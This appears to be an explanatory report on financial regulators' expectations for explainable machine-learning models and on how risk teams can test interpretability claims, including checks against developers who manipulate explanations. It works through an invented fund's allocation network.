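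*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists nine factors that a bank could use to classify a system's risk, including explainability, autonomy, financial impact and whether the bank can reverse a decision. A bank could therefore rate an opaque model as low-risk if the model's decisions have little financial impact and are easy to reverse. The framework is no more enforceable than the April guidance.

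### The euro area

A large bank in the euro area has a stronger reason to explain its internal capital models, because it can't use them without approval from the European Central Bank (ECB). These models estimate risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and investments scaled by their riskiness. The bank's minimum capital is a percentage of the total. In June 2024, internal models were used to calculate about 60% of risk-weighted assets for credit risk at the banks the ECB supervises directly (ECB, 2025).

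In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. The ECB wants such models to be "adequately explainable" and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. According to its answers to common questions (ECB, 2025), the guide covers capital models for credit risk, market risk and the risk that the other party to a trade will default. It does not cover a network that a bank uses only to choose investments.

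The ECB describes the guide as its understanding of the EU's capital regulation, and says in its newsletter that the guide applies the regulation's requirements "without altering or exceeding them" (ECB, 2025). The binding rules are therefore in the regulation. But a bank that interprets them differently from the ECB has to persuade the authority that will decide on its application, so few banks are likely to treat the guide as optional.

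The ECB kept the machine learning section when it updated its guide to internal models in June 2026. *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), by the consultancy Management Solutions, summarises the current version. A bank's validators must challenge whether the model needs to be so complex, and test it out-of-sample and on data from a later period. They must also examine how far the results depend on the chosen settings and on randomness in training. Developers must record details such as random seeds and data order so that someone else can reproduce the model.

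A bank must justify the features that drive its model's estimates and adapt its explanations to different audiences. If an explanation tool is itself a model, as SHAP and LIME arguably are, the bank must document the tool's limits. It must also use explanation techniques to look for instability and poor performance, and reassess the tools at least once a year.

These requirements are the most useful in this area because they allow for the possibility that the explanation is wrong. The attention to randomness also addresses a risk raised in the Bank of England paper, that a developer could train many similar networks and submit the one with the most convenient explanation. If validators have to retrain the network with other seeds, they are likely to notice that its explanation was unusual. However, the summary gives no figure for how much better a complex model must perform or how accurate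 a feature share must be.

Some other capital rules could favour a bad explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that two Dutch authorities were concerned about the requirement that a credit model's results be "plausible and intuitive". A machine-learning model can produce an estimate that seems odd but is closer to the truth. A bank could meet the requirement by choosing a network whose results look sensible, even if its explanation is unfaithful.

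The documentation rules have a similar gap. According to *Argo* (2025), a commentary on the guide by the consultancy iason, a model's documents should let an independent expert understand, replicate and assess it. An expert with the code, data and seeds could replicate the invented network exactly without knowing why it bought bonds.

### Other national and international standards

Most other authorities rely on general principles. The table draws mainly on the review by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues:

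| Authority | Models covered | What firms should show | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudential Regulation Authority (UK) | Models at banks that have permission to calculate capital with internal models | Users understand a model's merits and limits; poor explainability counts towards its complexity | Supervisory expectations |
| OSFI (Canada), guideline E-23 | Models at federally regulated financial institutions | In the 2023 draft, validators check that the relevant people can understand the model | Supervisory guideline, effective 1 May 2027 |
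| FINMA (Switzerland) | AI at the institutions it supervises | What drives the results, and how the system behaves under different conditions | Guidance |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore, fairness principles | AI-driven decisions about customers | Customers can ask about a decision, appeal and request a review | Non-binding principles |
| International Association of Insurance Supervisors | Insurers' AI systems | Meaningful explanations of outcomes, especially those that affect customers or solvency | Advice to national supervisors |

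FINMA looks more closely at explainability when a firm has to justify decisions to parties such as investors, clients or auditors. Its interest in how a model behaves under different conditions is promising, because a firm can demonstrate this only by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, and a list of feature shares would not be enough. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed broader guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions.

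The insurance supervisors' paper has the most detailed advice on when not to use a complex model. Insurers could limit themselves to simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. Supervisors could also require insurers to provide Shapley values or LIME with any complex system, while recognising the limits of these methods. If the risk is high or the explanation tools are inadequate, the insurer could choose a simpler model. This resembles Rudin's argument for readable models.

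The strictest rule concerns models that a firm buys from someone else. In its standards, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to treat an outside model as unfit for purpose if they don't fully understand it. Read literally, this rule would exclude almost any commercial deep network. Japan's regulator instead accepts that validators may have to work with the best information available. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

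### Which financial models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is a law, with fines for violations, and it places its heaviest duties on systems with high-risk uses. These uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The list doesn't include trading, choosing investments or lending to companies, and it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The legislators also say in the preamble that systems for calculating the capital of banks and insurers should not count as high-risk.

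However, Management Solutions notes that the ECB expects banks to use the ratings from their capital models in credit decisions. A network that calculates capital for mortgages may therefore also help decide who gets a mortgage, and this second use would make it high-risk.

A lender cannot assume that using a simpler model exempts it from the EU AI Act. When the ECB reviewed AI for credit scoring and fraud detection at 13 banks, it noted that it was still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

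The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Lenders should therefore confirm which date is in force before planning.

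### Reasons for a refused borrower

A borrower who has been refused a loan needs reasons for one decision, while a supervisor needs evidence about how the model treats everyone, including in conditions that haven't happened yet. For example, "You would have been offered the loan at an income of £45,000" may be what the borrower needs, but it doesn't show a supervisor how the model would perform in a recession.

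In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This amounts to a legal duty of faithfulness, but only for the reasons given in the refusal letter.

The commentary leaves the method open. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. These are different baselines, and in the earlier example of income and card use, changing the baseline changed which feature had the larger share. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same person different main reasons and both comply.

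Accurate reasons can also be useless to the applicant. Osterrieder (2025), in slides for a doctoral seminar, gives the example of an applicant who learns from SHAP that their ZIP code lowered their score. They can't easily change it, and the association may not be causal. But a supervisor would want to know about the ZIP code because it could be a proxy for race.

EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a person refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could describe how different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

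Guidelines on model risk mostly overlook these duties to customers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think the guidelines should include them, partly because a bank that treats customers badly can damage its own reputation. There is also a practical reason to include them, since a validation team that never sees the rejection letters may approve an accurate model that gives hundreds of people the wrong reason for their rejection.

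### Why opaque models face the heaviest demands

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of explanation methods:

- **Inaccuracy:** an explanation may not match how the model made its decision.
- **Instability:** a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation.
- **Failure to generalise:** an explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- **No ground truth:** there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
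- **Misleading interpretations:** a false explanation can look plausible, and a developer can manipulate a model to produce one.

The lack of an accepted measure is probably the most serious problem for supervisors, because the bank chooses the method and has an interest in the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research finding that post hoc explanations fail when the two sides have opposing interests, because several explanations of the same decision can be defensible. Supervisors can still test some claims. They may be unable to verify that "volatility 45%" is the one correct share, but they can rerun the network with average volatility and see whether the bond allocation falls to 45%.

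Under the guidelines, a bank first rates each model's risk, taking into account its importance, complexity and effect on customers. The higher the rating, the more often and more thoroughly the bank must document, validate and review the model. Opacity raises the rating, explicitly so in the British principles. The guidelines therefore make explainability matter more for the models that lack it, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic.

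A rule that demands more explanation for models that are harder to explain is not obviously flawed. Lenders also ask for more security from the borrowers least able to provide it, and for good reason. The rule becomes a problem only if it is impossible to satisfy. A bank would then have to give up the model or, more cheaply, produce an impressive-looking explanation that nobody has tested.

### Accepting a less explainable model

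Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that, as a first step, developers should have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing the two in various scenarios with very different inputs. This is close to Rudin's weaker proposal, that anyone introducing a black box should report how well readable models did, and it is hard to see a good argument against it.

Their more controversial proposal is to let regulators waive the explainability standard for a model that falls short of it, if the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, the shortfall is limited, and the bank adds safeguards. These could include frequent tests of whether the outputs stay consistent, closer monitoring, human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. For the most consequential uses, the bank would have to be ready to switch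 the model off quickly. They argue that banning such models would stop banks from using better tools to manage risk, which could leave customers and the financial system worse off.

The performance condition would be much easier to meet in lending than in investment. With hundreds of thousands of past loans, a bank can show that one model ranks borrowers better than another. A fund usually has too few monthly returns to show that a model with a slightly higher R² is better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also acknowledge, citing a paper by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones.

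The condition that the shortfall be limited is harder to apply. If there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, a regulator can't easily judge how far a model falls short. A waiver would then depend on how convincing the bank's explanation seems, which is the weakness the waiver was supposed to work around.

The safeguards also protect against some failures better than others. A network that relies on a spurious correlation can pass every consistency test because it makes the same mistake each time. A circuit breaker needs a signal that something has gone wrong. A trading desk sees its losses the same day, but a bank may not learn for a year or more that it underestimated defaults, and it keeps making bad loans in the meantime.

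### How an output floor would work

For models that set regulatory capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI only for certain types of risk, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor stops a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets too far below the figure from the regulator's standard method:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model's figure) and (floor × standard method's figure)

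Basel III, the current international standard, sets the floor at 72.5% for the bank as a whole. Suppose a bank has only one portfolio. The standard method gives €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, a deep network gives €6 billion, and the minimum capital is 8%. The 85% floor is invented:

| Floor | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital | Shortfall if the true figure is €9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
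| None | €6.0 billion | €480 million | €240 million |
| 72.5% | €7.25 billion | €580 million | €140 million |
| 85% | €8.5 billion | €680 million | €40 million |

The stricter floor removes most of the danger from a network that misses a third of the risk, without requiring the regulator to understand the network. But if the network is right, the bank must still hold €200 million more than the network's figure implies. That weakens the incentive to build a better model, which was the reason for allowing the network.

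A floor also has drawbacks. With the 85% floor, the bank's required capital would stay the same even if the network estimated higher risk and its figure rose from €6 billion to €8 billion. The bank might also shift towards loans that are riskier than the standard method assumes, since they would need no extra capital while the floor applies. The floor limits only the total, so it does not protect individual borrowers whom the network misjudges.

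### Doubts about human review

Almost every authority lists human oversight as one way to compensate for a model that people can't explain, but the reviewer doesn't understand the model either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a claim that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a supervisor might not understand a network even if the bank documented it completely. They add that supervisors will need training to assess explanations, and that even inherently interpretable models can be challenging.

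According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework distinguishes two kinds of human review. A human "in the loop" approves an output before anyone acts on it. A human "on the loop" watches the system and must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Practical ability is easy to neglect. For example, someone who has to approve 400 loans in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, enough time to notice a missing income figure but not to question a network's reasoning.

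European rules address the weaknesses of human oversight more explicitly. Under the AI Act, providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The ECB is also concerned about people trusting a model too little, which can make results worse if they overrule an accurate model on instinct. According to Management Solutions, banks must limit, monitor and justify cases in which staff override a model, especially a machine-learning model with many inputs.

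The insurance supervisors recommend that a system fail safely or pass the decision to a person when conditions are new or unexpected. This is sensible, but it gives the reviewer the hardest cases, where past data are least useful and an explanation of the network's behaviour may be least relevant. Human review is a stronger safeguard when the reviewer has information that the network lacks, such as something the borrower said by phone or news of a data supplier's error.

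### No minimum score for faithfulness

None of these authorities has set a minimum score for how faithful an explanation must be. The ECB's yearly assessment of explanation tools and the American rule on accurate reasons come closest. A bank has to decide for itself how to measure accuracy for the ECB's assessment and which baseline to use under the American rule.

Regulators set numerical standards for comparing one model with another. Under the Basel Committee's market risk rules, a bank compares two series of daily profits and losses for each trading desk over 250 days. One comes from the model that calculates the desk's capital, and the other from the models the desk uses to value its positions. If the Spearman correlation between them is below 0.70, the desk can't use its internal model for capital. To avoid any penalty, the desk needs a correlation above 0.80 and must also pass a second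 test that compares the two distributions. A supervisor could set a similar threshold for how well an explanation predicts a network's response to changes in its inputs.

Supervisors have reason to be cautious about setting a pass mark for faithfulness scores. The scores depend on the measure and its settings, so a developer who knew the pass mark could try different measures and settings until one passed. The profit test avoids much of this problem because the committee specifies exactly which two series to compare. An explanation standard would need to be equally precise, with the supervisor fixing the baseline, the changes to the inputs and the output to measure before the bank runs the test.

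## How a risk team can test an interpretability claim

There is no official pass mark, so each firm has to decide what evidence is enough. In a bank, model validators do this. A small fund might use its risk manager or hire an outside firm. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which contains the text of SR 26-2, the American agencies treat the rigour of a review as more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation. According to ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, outside validators are acceptable if they have the expertise and authority to challenge developers.

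The agencies call a good review "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts in the subject who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the firm to get a model changed. Firms can easily neglect standing, but without it a validator may show that the label "bear regime" is false and still be unable to get it removed from the manager's screen. Internal auditors then check whether the validators' work was rigorous, usually without repeating their tests.

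The developer should give the validator the code, the training data, the random seeds, the trained network, the exact settings of the explanation method, a statement of what the model is for, and a list of the versions the developer tried and discarded. Without that list, the validator cannot tell whether a good result came from skill or from picking the best of many attempts.

Firms don't always welcome this work. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that firms complained about cautious risk teams and traditional validation methods slowing down their AI projects. Many firms also think they already understand their own models. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had built themselves (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial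 firms*). But the respondents were assessing themselves, and a firm can know how a network was built without knowing whether its explanations are faithful.

The rest of this section takes the invented allocation network through a validation. All of its results and thresholds are invented too.

### Writing a claim that can fail

A risk team can't test the explanation "Volatility 45%" because it doesn't predict anything. If the explanation is that volatility accounts for 9 of the 20 extra points in bonds, a validator can check the arithmetic. But a manager will probably take it to mean that volatility was the main reason for the trade, and so that an ordinary level of volatility would have changed the allocation more than an ordinary level of any other input.

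This isn't true in the invented month. In the table of allocations used earlier to calculate the Shapley values, replacing volatility with its past values lowers the average bond allocation from 60% to 52%. Replacing momentum lowers it by the same 8 points, although momentum's share is only 30%.

The developer and validator therefore agree on two claims that can be wrong:

- In at least 80% of months, the feature with the largest share is the one whose replacement moves the bond allocation most.
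- The network has learned to recognise bear regimes.

The risk team also chooses the months, the baseline and the treatment of ties before running any test. Both claims are about the network, not the market.

### Skill first, then a simple benchmark

The validator first checks whether the network has forecasting skill, because explaining a network that has none only describes how it reacts to noise. The test covers ten years of data that the developer didn't use. The validator compares the network with a fixed mix of assets that has the same average holdings, so returns from simply owning a lot of bonds don't count as skill.

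After trading costs, the network has a Sharpe ratio of 0.90 and the fixed mix has 0.50. If the returns of two portfolios have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the gap between their Sharpe ratios is roughly

√(2 × (1 − ρ) ÷ number of years)

With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap is 0.14. The gap of 0.40 is almost three standard errors, so the network passes a threshold of two.

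The validator then trains an additive model with pairwise interactions on the same data. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.80, and its returns have a correlation of 0.95 with the network's. The difference in Sharpe ratio between the two models is 0.10, and its standard error is now also 0.10, so there is little evidence that the network is better. The investment committee could reasonably choose the additive model and skip most of the remaining tests. In this example, it keeps the network on condition that the additive model runs beside it.

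### Testing the shares and the regime label

| Test | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest share matches the largest effect | 80% of 60 months | 51 months (85%) | Pass |
| The network's internal features reveal the regime | F1 at least 0.10 above both the raw inputs and an untrained copy | 0.61, against 0.63 for raw inputs and 0.58 for the untrained copy | Fail |

For the first test, the validator replaces each feature with values from months when the other two features were similar, which keeps the inputs realistic. The claim passes, but not overwhelmingly. Always naming volatility would have been right in 36 of the 60 months (60%), and with so few months the true success rate could plausibly be from 74% to 92%.

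The second test uses labels that share no data with the inputs. The raw inputs predict the regime slightly better than the network does, so there is no sign that the network learned the concept in training. The developer can't keep "bear regime" as a reason for buying bonds, but can still show a regime probability from a separate statistical model if the screen presents it as a description of the market.

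The thresholds of 80%, 0.10 and two standard errors are matters of judgement. A fund whose managers use the network's feature shares to decide when to overrule it should require more than 80%. Setting the thresholds before seeing the results is more important than the exact values chosen.

### Retraining and stressed months

The validator then trains 20 copies of the network from different random seeds. In ordinary months, an average of 17 copies have the same top feature as the original. In stressed months, the average is 11, below the threshold of 16.

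The meaning of this failure depends on the allocations. If all the copies hold about 60% in bonds, they are producing similar allocations from different features, and the manager shouldn't assume the data support any one copy's top feature as the reason for the allocation. If the copies range from 40% to 80% in bonds, the random seed is determining the allocation, which is a bigger problem than the explanation.

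The stressed months should include some in which the network's usual trades would do poorly. October 2008 and March 2020 are obvious choices, but a network that buys bonds when shares look risky should also be tested on 2022, when shares and bonds fell together. The validator can use these months even if the network was trained on them, because the test compares the explanation with the network. Good returns in months used for training, however, would not be evidence of skill.

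### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Many firms rely on a person to approve what a model proposes. In *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese outlet Phoenix Finance reports that 80% of respondents to the British survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them much autonomy. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. The article also says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have doubts about human approval as a safeguard and think it more important to keep overall accountability.

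If explanations helped reviewers notice bad decisions, human approval would be a stronger safeguard. Experiments give little reason to assume that they do.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than those who didn't, and the result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

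The formula was a perfectly faithful explanation of the model, so unfaithfulness can't explain why people who saw it were worse at noticing the model's mistakes. Those people were better at predicting the model's output, which shows that understanding a model and noticing its mistakes are different skills. The researchers suspected information overload, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared when they added a note that the apartment was unusual. In another experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

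He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied loan decisions, which are closer to a bank's work. The 306 participants each judged ten applications. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the advice. Another also had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and other explanations, and another could discuss these explanations with a language model.

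| | Advice only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Switched from a wrong answer when the advice was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 65% | 63% |

Only the differences in the first row are statistically significant. The explanations made people follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. People who talked to the language model were also the worst at identifying the features that mattered most to the system, though they spent the most time on the task. Each participant saw only about three pieces of wrong advice, so the percentages in the first row are rough, but the drop from 57% to 11% is large enough to take seriously.

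Reviewers may also notice that an explanation looks wrong and approve the model anyway. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for networks that identify dog breeds. One network had learned to rely on photo backgrounds. Most participants saw that the explanations highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended selling the network. When integrated gradients produced the explanations, the median recommendation was 3 out of 5 for both this network and a sound one. Participants firmly rejected a network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they saw that its predictions were wrong.

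The type of explanation seems to affect people's decisions. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, gave 288 people eight loan requests each. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy while feature-based ones didn't, although people found the counterfactuals harder to understand. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on incorrect recommendations. A risk team therefore can't choose an explanation by asking managers which one they find clearest.

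These experiments mostly used members of the public, and an experienced portfolio manager may do better. The fund can find out by planting faults.

Suppose 12 reviewers each look at 20 past months. In half of them, the validator has introduced a fault, such as interest-rate data that stopped updating or a momentum figure with the wrong sign. The reviewers write down their own allocation, then see the network's allocation and decide whether to approve it. Half the time they see the real feature shares, and otherwise they see shares from a randomly chosen month, which serve as a placebo. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used this type of control in a large experiment and found that real explanations helped only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

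| | Real shares | Placebo shares |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 36 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Sound allocations rejected | 9 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

The difference in faults caught is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9. The fund has no evidence that the shares help, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. A trial this small would reliably detect only improvements of about 25 points or more. Detecting a rise from 55% to 65% would take roughly 370 faulty cases in each group, more than most funds could arrange.

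Even a better result would apply only to faults that the validator knew to plant. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes how explanations may miss faults that the reviewer doesn't already suspect, using medical images with an added tag that a network had learned to rely on.

After this trial, the fund shouldn't rely on the manager's approval to catch bad data. An automatic check that flags missing, outdated or unusual inputs would be cheaper and more reliable, and the apartment experiments suggest that such flags also help people.

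### Limits and monitoring

The validator has now found that the network has some skill, that the feature shares usually describe the network correctly in ordinary months, that the regime label is false, and that reviewers gain little from the explanation. A sensible decision might be to let the network manage £10 million of a £100 million fund and move the bond allocation by no more than 10 percentage points a month. The additive model would take over if an input is missing or the retrained copies disagree widely about the allocation. The screen would hide the shares whenever the copies disagree about the top feature.

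The American agencies mention limits on use and closer monitoring as controls for a model that a bank needs before validation is complete. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, recommends that banks make such exceptions rarely and set a deadline for fixing the problems. Without a deadline, a temporary exception can easily last for years.

Monitoring should cover the explanation as well as the returns. Each month, the validator can repeat the replacement test and record whether the largest share matched the largest effect. At the original success rate of 85%, about 10 of the next 12 months should match. An alarm set at 7 or fewer matches would go off by mistake only about 2% of the time. But if the true rate fell to 60%, the alarm would go off within the year only 56% of the time. Retesting past months after every retraining gives a faster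 answer than waiting for new ones.

A faithful explanation should change when market conditions do, so a change in the shares is not necessarily a fault. The validator should investigate when the shares change but the inputs and allocation don't, because someone may have changed the network or the explanation settings without telling the risk team.

### When a developer arranges the explanation

The validation so far assumes that the developer is honest. Adebayo and colleagues note that feature shares are easy to manipulate, and a developer whose bonus depends on approval has a motive to manipulate them. The simplest way is to train many networks and submit the one with the most respectable explanation. The Bank of England staff paper on credit-card defaults also raised this risk.

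SHAP and LIME commonly test a model on artificial inputs, which are often unrealistic. A lender could deliberately exploit this by building a model that decides real applications largely by postcode but applies a harmless income rule to any input that looks artificial. The tool would then report that income matters most and postcode hardly at all. Its arithmetic would be correct, but it would describe how the model treats artificial inputs rather than real applications.

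Several checks make this harder:

- The validator calculates the explanation independently, choosing the baseline and the sample after the developer has handed over the finished model.
- The validator tests the model on realistic changes, for example by swapping the postcodes of two real applicants with similar incomes and debts. If postcode supposedly has no influence, the scores should barely move.
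- The team retrains the model from the submitted code and data with new seeds, and looks for explanations that differ sharply from the developer's.
- The team confirms that the model in daily use is the same file that the validator tested.

Realistic swaps are probably the most valuable check, because a developer can't hide a rule from them without also changing how the model treats real customers. Using two explanation methods gives less protection if both rely on artificial inputs. None of these checks proves honesty, and all of them can miss a proxy. For example, if the developer removes the postcode but keeps the applicant's nearest branch, swapping postcodes won't show whether the model still uses location.

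### Models from vendors

Most of these tests need access that a vendor may refuse. Wraight reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British firms rated as highly important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Applying model risk principles to vendors' models was the most common governance difficulty, chosen by 54%.

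The American agencies accept that a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or method, but still expect it to understand the model's design, development data and performance. How much a risk team can verify depends on what the vendor provides:

| What the vendor provides | What the team can test | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Past outputs only | Skill, and comparison with a simple benchmark | Whether changing a feature changes the output |
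| Answers to inputs the team chooses | Also feature shares, counterfactuals and realistic swaps | Stability after retraining, and regimes inside the network |
| Code, data and weights | Everything described above | Whether the market will stay the same |

The ability to query a vendor's model is well worth negotiating for, because it lets a customer run most tests of how much each feature contributes to a prediction without exposing the vendor's secrets. Kernel SHAP, for example, needs only the model's outputs. But a vendor's claim that the network has "learned" bear markets is about the network's internals, and a customer who can't examine those should give the claim no weight.

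A team with this kind of access can also send the vendor the same 500 test cases every week. If the model is deterministic, a different answer to any case means the vendor has changed something, and the team can ask what. The contract should require notice of every retraining, since an explanation faithful to the old version may be wrong about the new one.

CRA suggests that validators at larger banks build their own benchmark models to check vendors' models. If a bank's additive model agrees with the vendor's network on 97% of loan decisions, the bank can concentrate on the other 3%. Smaller banks often can't afford this and have little power over a large vendor, so CRA sees a case for shared validation standards across the industry. One bank could then rely partly on tests that another had paid for, although it would still have to check the model on its own customers.

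### Whether a track record can replace an explanation

Some investors would skip these tests. They hire human managers based on their results, without reliably knowing why those managers make each trade, and could judge a network the same way. If the network makes money for long enough, an explanation seems unnecessary.

"Long enough" can be a very long time. The usual test of whether an average return differs from zero is the t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error. For a strategy with yearly Sharpe ratio SR,

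t = SR × √(number of years)

| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Years needed to reach t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

Even these figures are optimistic. A strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is 0.5 has only about an even chance of reaching t = 2 after 16 years, because its measured ratio is about as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it. Testing many strategies and discarding the failures makes the problem worse. If a developer tries 20 independent strategies that have no skill, there is a 37% chance that at least one reaches t = 2. Reducing that chance to what it would be for a single strategy requires a t of about 3.05, or 37 years of data at a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Most markets change and most networks are retrained within that time.

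A fund can arguably use a network before anyone has proven an interpretability claim about it, as long as the fund limits its losses. For example, it could let the network trade £10 million and shut it down after a loss of £1 million. The limit works whether or not anyone understands the network, and unlike an explanation, it protects against faults that no validator thought to test. This argument is strong for small amounts in markets where the fund can sell quickly. If the fund has to choose, it should choose a loss limit over a breakdown of each feature's share of a prediction.

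A loss limit is a poor test of whether a network has skill. Suppose a fund runs two networks, each with 10% annual volatility, and stops using either one if its portfolio falls 10% below its starting value. If returns are independent draws from a fixed normal distribution, a network with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a 30% chance of hitting the limit within three years, and a network with no skill has a 56% chance. So the fund would often drop a skilled network or keep an unskilled one.

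Limits also work badly when losses arrive all at once. A strategy that in effect sells insurance against crashes might earn 1% a month for nine years, then lose 40% in a morning, before anyone can sell. The earlier returns would not reveal this danger, but a test of how the network behaves in a simulated crash could.

Models with separate loss limits can also reach them at the same time. The American agencies ask banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. If a fund runs 20 networks, each with a £1 million loss limit, and all of them depend on the same volatility signal, it could lose £20 million in a week. Faithful feature shares would show this common dependence in time for the fund to reduce it.

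A track record is least useful for judging models that calculate regulatory capital. International credit risk rules aim for banks to hold enough capital to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand, and no bank has records going back that far. Supervisors therefore have to judge these models partly by their design and by how they respond to conditions nobody has yet observed.
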